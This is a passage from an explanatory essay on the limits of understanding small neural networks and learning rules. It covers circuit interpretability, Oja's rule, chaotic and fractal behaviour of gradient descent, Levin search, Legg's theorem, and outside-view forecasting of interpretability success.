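The explanations are good, but they cover small parts of the models. The team studied only three of the 20 tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. The description of the bracket circuit omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread across several components that also had other functions.

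The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a given total size, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models.

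*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts the zero weights as explained, which is fair but makes the overall total look more impressive.

### Tiny networks fitted to animals' choices

Some networks are so small that a graph can show everything they do. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people. In one experiment, monkeys chose repeatedly between two options. One gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, until these probabilities swapped without warning.

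A one-neuron network of this kind tracks only how strongly the monkey prefers one option to the other. Each trial has four possible outcomes, because the monkey picks one of two options and either gets a reward or doesn't. The whole mechanism therefore fits on a graph with four curves, each showing how much one outcome changes the preference from any starting point. To predict the monkey's next choice, someone could find the current preference on the graph, read the change off the curve for the latest outcome, and repeat after each trial.

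The curves for one monkey showed that unrewarded choices moved it towards no preference and that unexpected rewards changed its preference a lot. Both effects appear in a standard model of learning from rewards. The curves also bent in ways the standard models didn't predict, which meant the monkey's rate of learning depended on how strong its preference already was.

A two-neuron network has to be plotted as a map of arrows instead of as curves. For the same monkey, the map showed that when a choice went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in the usual theory it drifts towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This is excellent understanding by the tests used for circuits, because people found a rule in the network, wrote it in one line, and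 got it to work in another model.

The networks also predicted animals' choices better than over 30 existing models, usually with only one to four neurons. Predicting people's choices, in more complicated tasks, took between five and 20. Nobody can draw the full behaviour of a network that size on a flat page, so Ji-An and colleagues summarised it with approximate linear rules.

The network understood this way models a monkey's choices, but the monkey's brain could produce the same choices through a different mechanism, just as Prinz's model circuits produced the same rhythm with different connections.

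### Many explanations for one network

Two different explanations of the same network might both pass all the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output.

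They first tested every possible circuit within the network by removing everything else, and found 85 that still computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can have several interpretations. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of its two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if any activity above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if only activity above 1.5 counts. Both descriptions fit the neuron's activity, and a few such choices in each circuit quickly multiply the number of possible interpretations.

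Méloux and colleagues also started with two possible algorithms and looked for each one inside the network. They matched an algorithm's steps to neurons, then changed some neurons' activity to what it would have been for a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matchings that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

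The number of circuit interpretations grew rapidly with the size of the network. The median was 38 in networks with two neurons per layer and 910,000 in networks with five. None of the networks had only one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but didn't eliminate the ambiguity. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

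A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is one explanation that works, but there may be thousands of others. This is a serious objection to many claims to have found "the" circuit for something.

The existence of rival explanations matters less if the purpose of an explanation is to predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. However, their rival explanations assign different roles to particular neurons, so someone who wanted to repair or alter the network would need to know which was right.

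Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that a rival should be rejected for having one extra component. They have more hope for stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of a network's activity and to justify leaving anything out. Such tests should eliminate many of the 85 circuits, because most of them ignore neurons that are active in the full network.

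Some of the tests described earlier are already stricter. Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. If damaging a circuit ruins the model's performance, no separate circuit can do the whole job, although there might be others that share some of its parts. Proofs of accuracy go further because they have to account for everything in the network.

Many of the rival interpretations also come from describing neurons in terms that don't fit them. The neuron that can be 0, 1 or 2 counts how many inputs are on, so there is no need to classify it as an OR gate or an AND gate. ARC's analysis of its 10-parameter network used the neurons' exact levels throughout, so this ambiguity never arose. The objection is therefore weaker against explanations that follow a network's arithmetic than against those that replace it with a few labels.

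### What the explained networks have in common

Researchers mostly chose these networks because they seemed likely to be understandable. Modular addition is an exact task, the networks trained on it had fewer than 13,000 possible inputs, and mathematicians already had a theory of waves on a circle that suits the task. The training methods also made the networks easier to understand. Nanda and colleagues penalised large weights, and without some pressure of this kind the networks never suddenly improved on unseen sums. Gao and colleagues forced their models to have simple wiring, and Ji-An and colleagues used as few neurons as they could.

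The number of parameters seems to matter much less. In a Pizza network, hundreds of neurons do the same job in slightly different directions, so one formula describes them all and becomes more accurate with more neurons. ARC's 16-neuron network also has an exact task, but nobody has found a formula like this for its neurons.

A network can also look incomprehensible because people are describing it in the wrong terms. Researchers who studied modular multiplication using the waves that suit addition found a mixture of every frequency, which suggested a much less understandable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network is simple if each number is first relabelled by its exponent when written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding the exponents to get 9, then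 subtracting 6 because the powers repeat every six steps. The result is 3³, which equals 6 modulo 7, as does 4 × 5. With these labels, only a few frequencies remain, and the network multiplies by adding on a circle.

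## Whether a small learning algorithm can be understood

The program that trained the modular addition network is short and contains nothing about circles or cosines. It runs the network on some sums, calculates how each parameter affects the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

Understanding a learning algorithm can mean understanding the learning rule, the course of learning, or what the network has learned. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the network's parameters in response to data. The course of learning is the path the parameters take. For modular addition, that path included a long stretch of memorising before performance on new sums jumped. What the network has learned is the mechanism it ends up with. Engineers knew the learning rule for modular addition from the start, but researchers needed years to work out the mechanism.

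### Oja's rule

People understand nearly everything about at least one learning rule. It starts from the old idea that neurons that fire together wire together. In a simple model neuron, the output y is the weighted total of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. After each set of inputs, the simplest version of the idea adds η·y·xᵢ to each weight wᵢ, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Larger weights then produce larger outputs, which produce still larger weights. As the course chapter *Oja's Rule and Principal Component Analysis* explains, the weights end up pointing in a useful direction but grow without limit.

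Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, fixed this with one extra term:

change in wᵢ = η·y·(xᵢ − y·wᵢ)

The extra term keeps the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) close to 1. If the length is 1 before a step, the original rule increases it to about 1 + ηy². Dividing each weight by this new length would subtract about ηy²wᵢ from it, which is the amount the extra term subtracts.

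Oja's neuron finds the direction in which its inputs vary most. To see why, suppose there are two inputs that average zero, and plot each pair as a point. The points form an elongated cloud. Let a be the part of the weights that lies along the cloud's long axis and b the part along its short axis, and let A and B be the variances of the inputs in those directions, so that A is larger than B. If η is small, no single input matters much, and the weights follow the average changes:

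average change in a = η·a·(A − V)

average change in b = η·b·(B − V)

Here V is the neuron's average squared output, Aa² + Bb². The V term shrinks a and b by the same fraction, but a gains proportionally more, so the ratio of b to a keeps falling. With A = 3, B = 1 and η = 0.01, if b started five times as large as a and the neuron followed the averages exactly, b would be about 1 per cent of a after 300 inputs.

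Once b is negligible, V is just Aa², and the average change in a is ηA·a(1 − a²). This is positive when a is between 0 and 1 and negative when a is above 1, so a settles at 1. (If a starts out negative, it settles at −1, which is the same axis pointing the other way.)

The explanation also shows when the rule will fail. According to lecture slides from MIT, η has to shrink over time for the weights to settle completely, and if two directions tie for the greatest variance, the result is a mixture of the two that depends on the starting weights. The slides also show how to adapt the procedure to find the direction with the second most variance, by removing the first direction from the data and running the rule again.

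This meets the standard of full understanding for the rule and the course of learning, but it describes what the neuron learns only in general terms. If the inputs were a thousand measurements from a factory, the neuron would end up with a thousand weights, and somebody would still have to study the factory to work out what that combination of measurements meant. Whether living neurons follow the rule is a separate question, and nobody has shown directly that they do.

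### Gradient descent with one parameter

The argument about Oja's rule assumed a small learning rate. With a large one, the formula that made *a* settle at 1 can produce chaos. Hofmann (2026) works out the details in *The Map Behind the Flow*, using the same formula as an example of gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks.

Gradient descent changes a parameter by the slope of the loss times a step size s, in the downhill direction. Hofmann's loss is (w² − 1)²/4, which is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. Its slope is w(w² − 1), so each step is

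new w = w − s·w(w² − 1).

This is the formula for a, with s in place of ηA. If w is close to 1, so that w = 1 + e for a small error e, the slope is about 2e and a step turns the error into (1 − 2s)e. When s is 0.4, each step cuts the error to about a fifth. When s is 0.9, w overshoots 1 but ends up closer to it. When s is more than 1, w lands further from 1 on the other side, so it can't settle there.

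Seven steps are enough to see the difference:

| Step | s = 0.4 | s = 1.1 | s = 2 | s = 2, from a slightly different start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.913 | 1.250 | 1.251 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 1.080 | −0.156 | −0.166 |
| 3 | 0.915 | 0.881 | −0.461 | −0.488 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 1.098 | −1.187 | −1.232 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.850 | −0.215 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 1.109 | −0.624 | 0.133 |
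| 7 | 1.000 | 0.828 | −1.386 | 0.394 |

With s = 0.4, w goes straight to 1. With s = 1.1, it settles into alternating between about 0.815 and 1.116. With s = 2, it never settles, and two runs that start 0.001 apart no longer resemble each other by the seventh step.

Hofmann gives the full list of possibilities, for runs that don't start too far from zero:

| Step size | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.828 | w settles at 1 or −1, and the loss falls at every step |
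| 0.828 to 1 | w still settles, but the loss may rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | w alternates between two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | w cycles through four values, then eight, then sixteen, and so on |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | Mostly chaos, interrupted by ranges with regular cycles |
| 1.598 to 2 | The same, but w can now wander between positive and negative values |
| Above 2 | Almost every run flies off to infinity |

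Most of these thresholds have exact formulas. For instance, 1.236 is √5 − 1, rounded. Biologists and mathematicians were studying equivalent formulas in the 1970s, long before the mathematics was used here.

Even at s = 2, where the algorithm is chaotic, an exact formula gives w after any number of steps. If the starting value is written as √2·cos θ, each step triples the angle θ and reverses the sign, so after n steps w is √2·cos(3ⁿθ), with a minus sign if n is odd. Any error in θ also triples at each step, so an error of one millionth grows to more than a radian in 13 steps, which makes the prediction useless. Predicting w after 100 steps would take a starting value accurate to about 48 decimal places. Someone could therefore know the rule, the reason for the chaos and the exact formula, and still be unable to predict whether w will be positive or negative after 100 steps.

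Larger models behave similarly. *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) shows that a formula of this type describes how the training loss changes in several simple regression models. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds the same route to chaos, through cycles that keep doubling in length, when the loss is a smooth bowl with small ripples. Large steps are also common in practice. Hofmann cites experiments in which the training of ordinary networks drifted to the edge of stability by itself and then kept making progress while oscillating.

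### Fractal boundaries between success and failure

With one parameter, step sizes below 2 work and those above 2 send w to infinity. In larger networks, the boundary between step sizes that work and those that don't can be extremely complicated.

In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a small network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 neurons and 272 parameters. Each of the two layers of weights had its own step size. He trained the network from the same starting weights with millions of combinations of the two step sizes, and coloured each combination blue if training converged and red if it diverged. He then zoomed in on the boundary between the colours about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

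The boundary showed new detail across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale, which makes it a fractal. It was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a single training example and one in which each step used a random sample of the data. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve so crinkled that it fills an area has dimension 2. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks for similar boundaries in transformers like those in language models, Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98.

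A fractal boundary can arise even without a network. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, trained one parameter x on the loss x² + ε·cos(2πx/λ), a bowl with ripples of height ε and width λ. The boundary of the step sizes that made training diverge was fractal only when ε/λ² was above roughly 1/(2π²), or 0.05. Above that value, the ripples are steep enough for the loss to curve downwards in places. According to Liu, the boundary is fractal because a small change in step size then puts x somewhere with a very different slope, and the difference grows with each step.

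*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) proves similar results for a slightly larger problem, in which gradient descent has to find two numbers, u and v, whose product is a given target. It gives an exact formula for the largest step size that works from a given start, which holds for almost all starts. For example, with a target of 1 and a start of u = 3 and v = 1, the largest step size is about 0.44. The boundary between the starts that succeed and the starts that fail is smooth. But close to it, a change in the start too small to measure can determine whether training ends near u = v = 1, ends with one number enormous and the other tiny, or gets stuck at zero. When Liang and Montúfar added a penalty for large numbers, which is common in practice, the boundary became a fractal.

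These results limit what anyone can predict about a run close to the boundary, and the best settings are often close to it. Far from the boundary, small changes in the settings make little difference. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to zoom in on, and notes that parts of the boundary aren't fractal. For instance, if the first layer's step size is close to zero, only the second layer learns, and its behaviour has a known formula.

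### Simple learners with unreadable results

Even when learning goes smoothly, a simple rule can produce a mechanism that nobody can understand. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram built learners so simple that one picture can show everything they do. One is a grid of black and white cells like Rule 110, but with two update rules and a table that determines which rule applies at each position. The table's entries take the place of a network's weights.

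Wolfram's learning rule is about as simple as one can be:

1. Change one entry in the table at random.
2. Run the grid and see how far the result is from the goal.
3. Undo the change if it made the result worse, then return to step 1.

In one test, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The learner reliably succeeded. Different runs found different tables, most of which looked haphazard. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, with the second rule in a single well-chosen position, but random changes don't normally find it. Other learners of this kind learned to calculate a function after 50,000 changes and to perform logical operations on three inputs.

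Wolfram concludes that training selects behaviour that happens to perform the task, rather than building a structured mechanism. Simple programs, in his view, already produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour to select from. If the selected behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find its outcome is to run every step, nobody should expect a general explanation of how a trained system works. Wolfram allows for "pockets" of simpler behaviour that people could describe, but doubts that they will be the parts people care about.

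The experiments are weaker evidence for this than for the claim that simple rules can learn. Wolfram judged mostly by eye that there was no mechanism. The weights of the modular addition network also look haphazard until someone breaks them down into waves, and ARC needed careful algebra to explain even ten parameters. The task matters too, because dying out after exactly 50 steps is an arbitrary goal with no theory behind it, unlike modular addition. The learning rule also gave no credit for simplicity.

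Still, clutter left over from random changes can't be the whole reason the tables are hard to read. Wolfram also searched for the smallest tables that perform certain logical operations, and those had no obvious structure either. A table he built by ordinary engineering was easy to follow but considerably larger. So the smallest solution to a problem may not be the easiest to understand.

### Levin's universal search

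The gap between a rule and its results is widest in a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. It applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. In outline:

1. Start with k = 1.
2. Run every program of up to k bits. A program of l bits gets 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps, so shorter programs get more time.
3. Check everything the programs output, and stop if any of it solves the problem.
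4. Otherwise add 1 to k and return to step 2.

The method avoids the halting problem by cutting off every program after a fixed number of steps. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search will find a solution in roughly 2ˡ × t steps, given a suitable way of coding programs. For large enough problems of a given type, the search is therefore as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. That factor makes the search impractical, since it is about 10³⁰ for a program of only 100 bits.

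Anyone can understand this algorithm in a few minutes. But it can run any program, including programs nobody could follow, and understanding the search doesn't help explain the program it finds. A user would know the answer was right, because the search checked it, but wouldn't know why the program worked.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved in 2006 that in one sense a very powerful learner can't be very simple, although Levin's method suggests that it can. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* is about programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg asks how long a predictor has to be to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate.

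The proof starts by constructing, for any predictor, a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one it predicts. For example, if the predictor first guesses 0 and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is the simple pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is hardly any longer than the predictor. Every short predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a short program generates. To learn all the sequences generated by programs of up to n bits, a predictor must be at least about n bits long.

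Legg then shows that beyond some point nobody can prove how powerful a predictor is. Suppose a set of axioms could prove that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a very large n. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the fact that a predictor this powerful can't have one. Legg estimates that for reasonable sets of axioms, this limit is about 1,000 bits.

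A predictor can be long without being hard to understand. Legg's own example shows this, although Legg concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mostly by experiment because such predictors will be too complex to analyse. The predictor in the example learns every sequence up to n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until h of them have produced enough symbols, and follows one that matches the sequence so far, where h is the number of those programs that go on producing symbols forever. The method takes one sentence to explain, and nearly all of the predictor's length is the number h. When n is large, nobody can prove that a particular value of h is correct.

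The theorem also depends on sequences that nobody will ever encounter. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, for large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Only slower sequences require long predictors. This short predictor is also impractical, because after 100 symbols it would need up to about 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next prediction. Legg allows predictors unlimited time and data, and accepts that a more realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, which would make the analysis much harder. So although no short predictor can learn everything, the theorem leaves open whether one could learn quickly in the world that animals and people live in.

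### Whether the brain's learning algorithm is simple

People argue about whether the brain itself is a learner of this kind. The best-known argument that its design is fairly simple comes from the size of the genome. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook on neural networks, works through the numbers:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions. Each position holds one of four letters, or two bits, which makes 250 million bits.
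2. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. If it is half, the difference between the two species' brains comes to 125 million bits.
3. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible.
4. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Describing each one with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits, half a billion times as many.

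The genome can therefore specify only a general layout for the brain and some principles by which its connections develop and learn, not each individual connection. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could probably together understand the layout and principles.

Counting only the DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees may leave out the most important principles, because chimpanzees also think and learn. Nielsen acknowledges this but guesses otherwise. The whole human genome has about 3 billion positions, or 6 billion bits, which is still far less than it would take to describe the brain's connections.

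A more serious problem is that something that takes few bits to describe can still be hard to understand. ARC's 16-neuron network takes at most 13,824 bits, and nobody has fully explained it. Nielsen's figure is about 9,000 times as large. The argument also applies only to what people inherit. It puts a limit on the complexity of the brain's learning rules and initial layout, but almost no limit on the complexity of what an adult brain has learned.

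Experiments on ferrets lend some support to the idea of common principles. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported that they had rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. This region developed a somewhat disorderly version of the map that normally forms in the visual region, and the ferrets learned to respond to lights. But the tests of their vision were crude, and even if one learning process suits both sight and hearing, it might not account for everything else the brain does.

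Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that no single principle explains intelligence. He argued that it comes from the diversity of the brain, which has hundreds of regions with different structures and, in many cases, different functions. Some behaviours are common to all human cultures, which suggests that evolution built them in separately. Nielsen replies that different structures could still come from the same principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets. That is possible, but the comparison isn't evidence that such principles exist.

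Nielsen recommends that researchers act as though a simple algorithm exists, because optimists try more things, but he doubts that anyone will find one. He predicts that no program of up to a thousand lines will ever produce artificial intelligence. It is hard to say what would disprove this, because a thousand-line program might become intelligent after training on billions of words, but most of its knowledge would have come from those words.

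Byrnes suggests that both sides may be right about different parts of the brain. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* describes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a model of the world and uses it to choose actions that bring rewards. On this view, a small patch of neocortex does much the same calculation in a human as in a rat, and humans mainly have more neocortex. Other parts, such as the brainstem and the hypothalamus, contain instincts that evolution tuned one at a time. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, in which case its exact form would have no simple explanation.

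Byrnes calls part of this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and says that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. Even on Byrnes's view, human intelligence would require more than a uniform neocortex, including the right initial connections between regions and signals from the rest of the brain that mark some things, such as speech, as worth attention. Those signals may depend on the instincts that Byrnes expects to be hard to explain.

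The essay claims that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. One reader objected that "principles" must mean general algorithms for the human but every molecular detail for the worm. Byrnes largely conceded this in an added clarification. He wrote that it is feasible, even for the worm, to explain how a nervous system produces a particular set of behaviours, but not to explain every way in which the worm's design helps it survive and reproduce.

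## What can be inferred from similar cases

Suppose someone trains a network of a hundred neurons to do something useful, and nobody has looked inside it yet. One way to estimate how likely it is that people could fully understand it is to find similar circuits and see how often people managed to explain them. The estimate depends on which circuits count as similar and how those circuits came to people's attention.

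### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the estimates ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert whose own estimate had been in that range, how other teams had done from the same point. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that the others had taken between seven and ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team carried on anyway and the book took another eight years.

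Fox had two kinds of information but used only one until somebody asked. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, call them singular and distributional. For a new novel, the plot and style are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases (its reference class) turned out, without examining its own details. Taking the inside view means working from those details. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

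Thinking harder about the details can make a forecast worse. *Inside Outside View* describes an experiment in which students pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students who hadn't pictured it expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

Part of the trouble is that people misjudge the combined chance of the many unlikely things that could delay a building, as Kahneman and Tversky point out. Similarly, someone with a 95 per cent chance of explaining each of 20 neurons in a circuit has only a 36 per cent chance of explaining them all, if the chances are independent.

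Kahneman claims that the outside view gives roughly the right answer if the reference class is properly chosen, and choosing one for textbooks was easy. He calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke" and doesn't offer the textbook as proof that the method works.

### Looser comparisons under the same name

People now use "outside view" for much more than predicting from a reference class. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, distrusting claims that sound weird, and correcting a guess for a known bias. One forecasting model appears on both this list and the list of inside views. Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and complains that the others benefit from its good reputation. Kokotajlo proposes naming the method instead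 of using the term. In this scheme, an analogy is like a reference class but can use fewer and less similar cases.

One reviewer thought this went too far, since people misuse plenty of good words, and suggested only that speakers pause to say what they mean. Another reader kept the term for what seemed to be a real difference between looking at patterns across cases and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo's distinction is still useful here. "Busy beavers are tiny and baffling, so a tiny circuit could be baffling" is an analogy, which shows what could happen but not how often.

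The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how similar past cases must be, in a mailing list argument over when advanced AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that the cases must be close to independent draws from one population, as if somebody had tried "pretty much the same thing" a dozen times. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition. He suggested collecting predictions of events that the forecaster had called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should pick that class and not, say, predictions by people whose names end in N. If you already have a conclusion in mind, it will influence which class you choose. *Inside Outside View* credits Yudkowsky with the term "reference class tennis" for the resulting exchanges.

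By Yudkowsky's standard, there is no outside view of a circuit nobody has examined yet, because there aren't a dozen nearly identical attempts to compare it with. Hanson's looser standard still allows some comparison. *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reports an interview in which Kahneman said that Bent Flyvbjerg at Oxford was now the expert on choosing a reference class, and that he would probably advise trying several. If they give roughly the same answer, it is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

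### Five reference classes for a small circuit

People who argue about small circuits mostly draw on five classes, and these don't agree.

| Reference class | Record so far | What it suggests for an unopened circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Small programs | People have settled every five-state machine, but not Antihydra | Almost certain success with a random one, perhaps none with the hardest |
| Artificially evolved circuits | Beer explained a 14-neuron agent, and Thompson and Layzell explained most of a chip | Success or near success, after a great deal of work |
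| Small nervous systems | Good accounts of a rhythm, a compass and some reflexes, but not of a whole worm | A known function and an outline of the mechanism, with gaps |
| Engineered machines | Their designers understand them | Success, if there is a design to find |
| Past scientific puzzles | Some had a simple answer | Success, once someone has the right idea |

Some patterns have a simple explanation, such as the roughly equal numbers of males and females in most sexually reproducing species. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the numbers are equal. This argument, known as Fisher's principle, needs no facts about any animal's cells. But *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay about explaining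 large networks, calls precise successes like this one extremely rare in biology. Other puzzles remain unsolved, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* mentions. It concerns an obvious pattern in a function that is simple to define, but mathematicians have worked on it for about 150 years without finding out why the pattern holds, if it always does.

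Choosing among the five classes involves a trade-off that Kahneman and Tversky describe for books. The widest class has the best statistics but its members may have little in common with the case at hand, while the narrowest is the most natural comparison but may have almost no members. For a trained network with an exact task, the narrowest class is something like AlgZoo. In its best-studied family, people fully understand the networks with two neurons, more or less understand those with four, and do not yet fully understand those with sixteen. People have explained most of what modular addition networks do, even though these have hundreds of neurons and extrapolating from AlgZoo would suggest giving up at a hundred.

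Sometimes a different question has a better reference class. Kahneman and Tversky note that the costs of two development projects may be impossible to compare, while the percentages by which they go over budget are easy to compare. For circuits, one could ask how reliable early expert verdicts have been. Radó and Brady were both too pessimistic about busy beavers, and the first claim to have fully explained modular addition was too optimistic. So both optimistic and pessimistic expert verdicts deserve some distrust. But these are only three cases, and people are more likely to recount verdicts that were later overturned.

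### How the cases were selected

Fox could remember the teams that failed. If he had judged only by the finished textbooks on the ministry's shelves, he would have found a failure rate of zero.

The record on small circuits has similar gaps. Busy beavers come from a search for the longest run, and the six-state machines that people still discuss are the ones left after programs settled billions of others. These machines prove that hard cases exist but are a poor guide to how common such cases are. Published explanations are biased towards easy cases, because a team that spends a year on a network and explains nothing may have nothing to publish. ARC's account of its failure with 16 neurons is unusually valuable for that reason. Gao and colleagues studied only three of their 20 tasks by hand, and chose ones that looked simple. Biologists also choose their animals partly for convenience. The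 stomatogastric ganglion has large cells that an expert can recognise in every crab, and the worm has few enough neurons to map.

Suppose a journal has published reports on 20 small circuits. The researchers fully explained 18 and gave up on two. What share of all small circuits could people explain?

| How the reports came to be in the journal | Share that people could explain |
|---|---|
| Researchers picked circuits at random and published every attempt | 90% |
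| They picked at random and published every success, but only one failure in ten | 47% |
| They published in the same way, and tried only the quarter of circuits that looked easiest | Between 12% and 87% |
| They published every attempt, but left out the half of all circuits that anyone could explain at a glance | 95% |

In the second row, the two published failures stand for about 20, so the true record is 18 successes in 38 attempts. In general,

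true odds of success = published odds × (chance of publishing a failure ÷ chance of publishing a success),

which here is 9 × 0.1, or 0.9 to 1. In the third row, people can explain 47 per cent of the easiest quarter, or 12 per cent of all circuits. The journal contains no information about the other three quarters, so the total could be anything from 12 per cent to 87. In the last row, people can explain the easy half and 90 per cent of the rest.

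In every row, a reader of the journal sees the same 18 successes and two failures. If the researchers picked circuits at random, a sample of 20 would put the true success rate between roughly 70 and 97 per cent. That range is narrower than the differences between the rows, so more reports wouldn't help much.

Nobody knows the real publication rates for circuits. The only complete record covers five-state Turing machines, where the proof accounts for every machine, but they resemble neural circuits less than anything else in the five classes.

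A circuit that nobody has yet understood is also a selected case. If people are asking about it because a first attempt to understand it failed, the right comparison is with other circuits that people also failed to understand at first.

### Byrnes's argument from usefulness

Steven Byrnes's essay doesn't estimate a success rate. It argues from the fact that circuits in a brain are there because they do something useful. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

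1. Simple parts can produce a recognisable pattern of behaviour for very complicated reasons. Sometimes the best explanation available may be that somebody simulated the parts and that is what happened.
2. Neurons aren't simple parts. Each has a main job, but probably also dozens of side effects that evolution sometimes puts to use. (A dendrite, one of a neuron's branches, is also a spring if something tugs on it.)
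3. So the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are, in practice, inscrutable.
4. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit is useful, people should therefore be able to say what it does and why that helps.
5. Once they can say that, they can write ordinary computer code that does the same useful thing.

Byrnes's favourite example is the neural circuit that controls the crab's stomach. The mechanism that generates its rhythm is very complicated, but the circuit's function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with a single line of Python.

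The evidence for the first three steps has weakened since 2020. Byrnes supposed a good physicist could get at least a vague idea of how Thompson's evolved circuit worked, but Thompson and Layzell had already understood it considerably better than that. People have since settled the five-state machines. For the crab and the fly's motion detector, Byrnes relied on passages from *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, and says he hadn't checked its references. The crab's rhythm is better understood than those passages suggest, although the dispute about the fly continues. But the argument requires only that some circuits resist explanation, and the 16-neuron network still does.

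The fourth step is the weakest, because a circuit can be useful without exploiting any regularity simple enough to state in a sentence. If a network has memorised a thousand unrelated facts, the only full description of what it does is the list of those facts. Byrnes accepts something like this for some instincts, and is most confident in the step for the neocortex.

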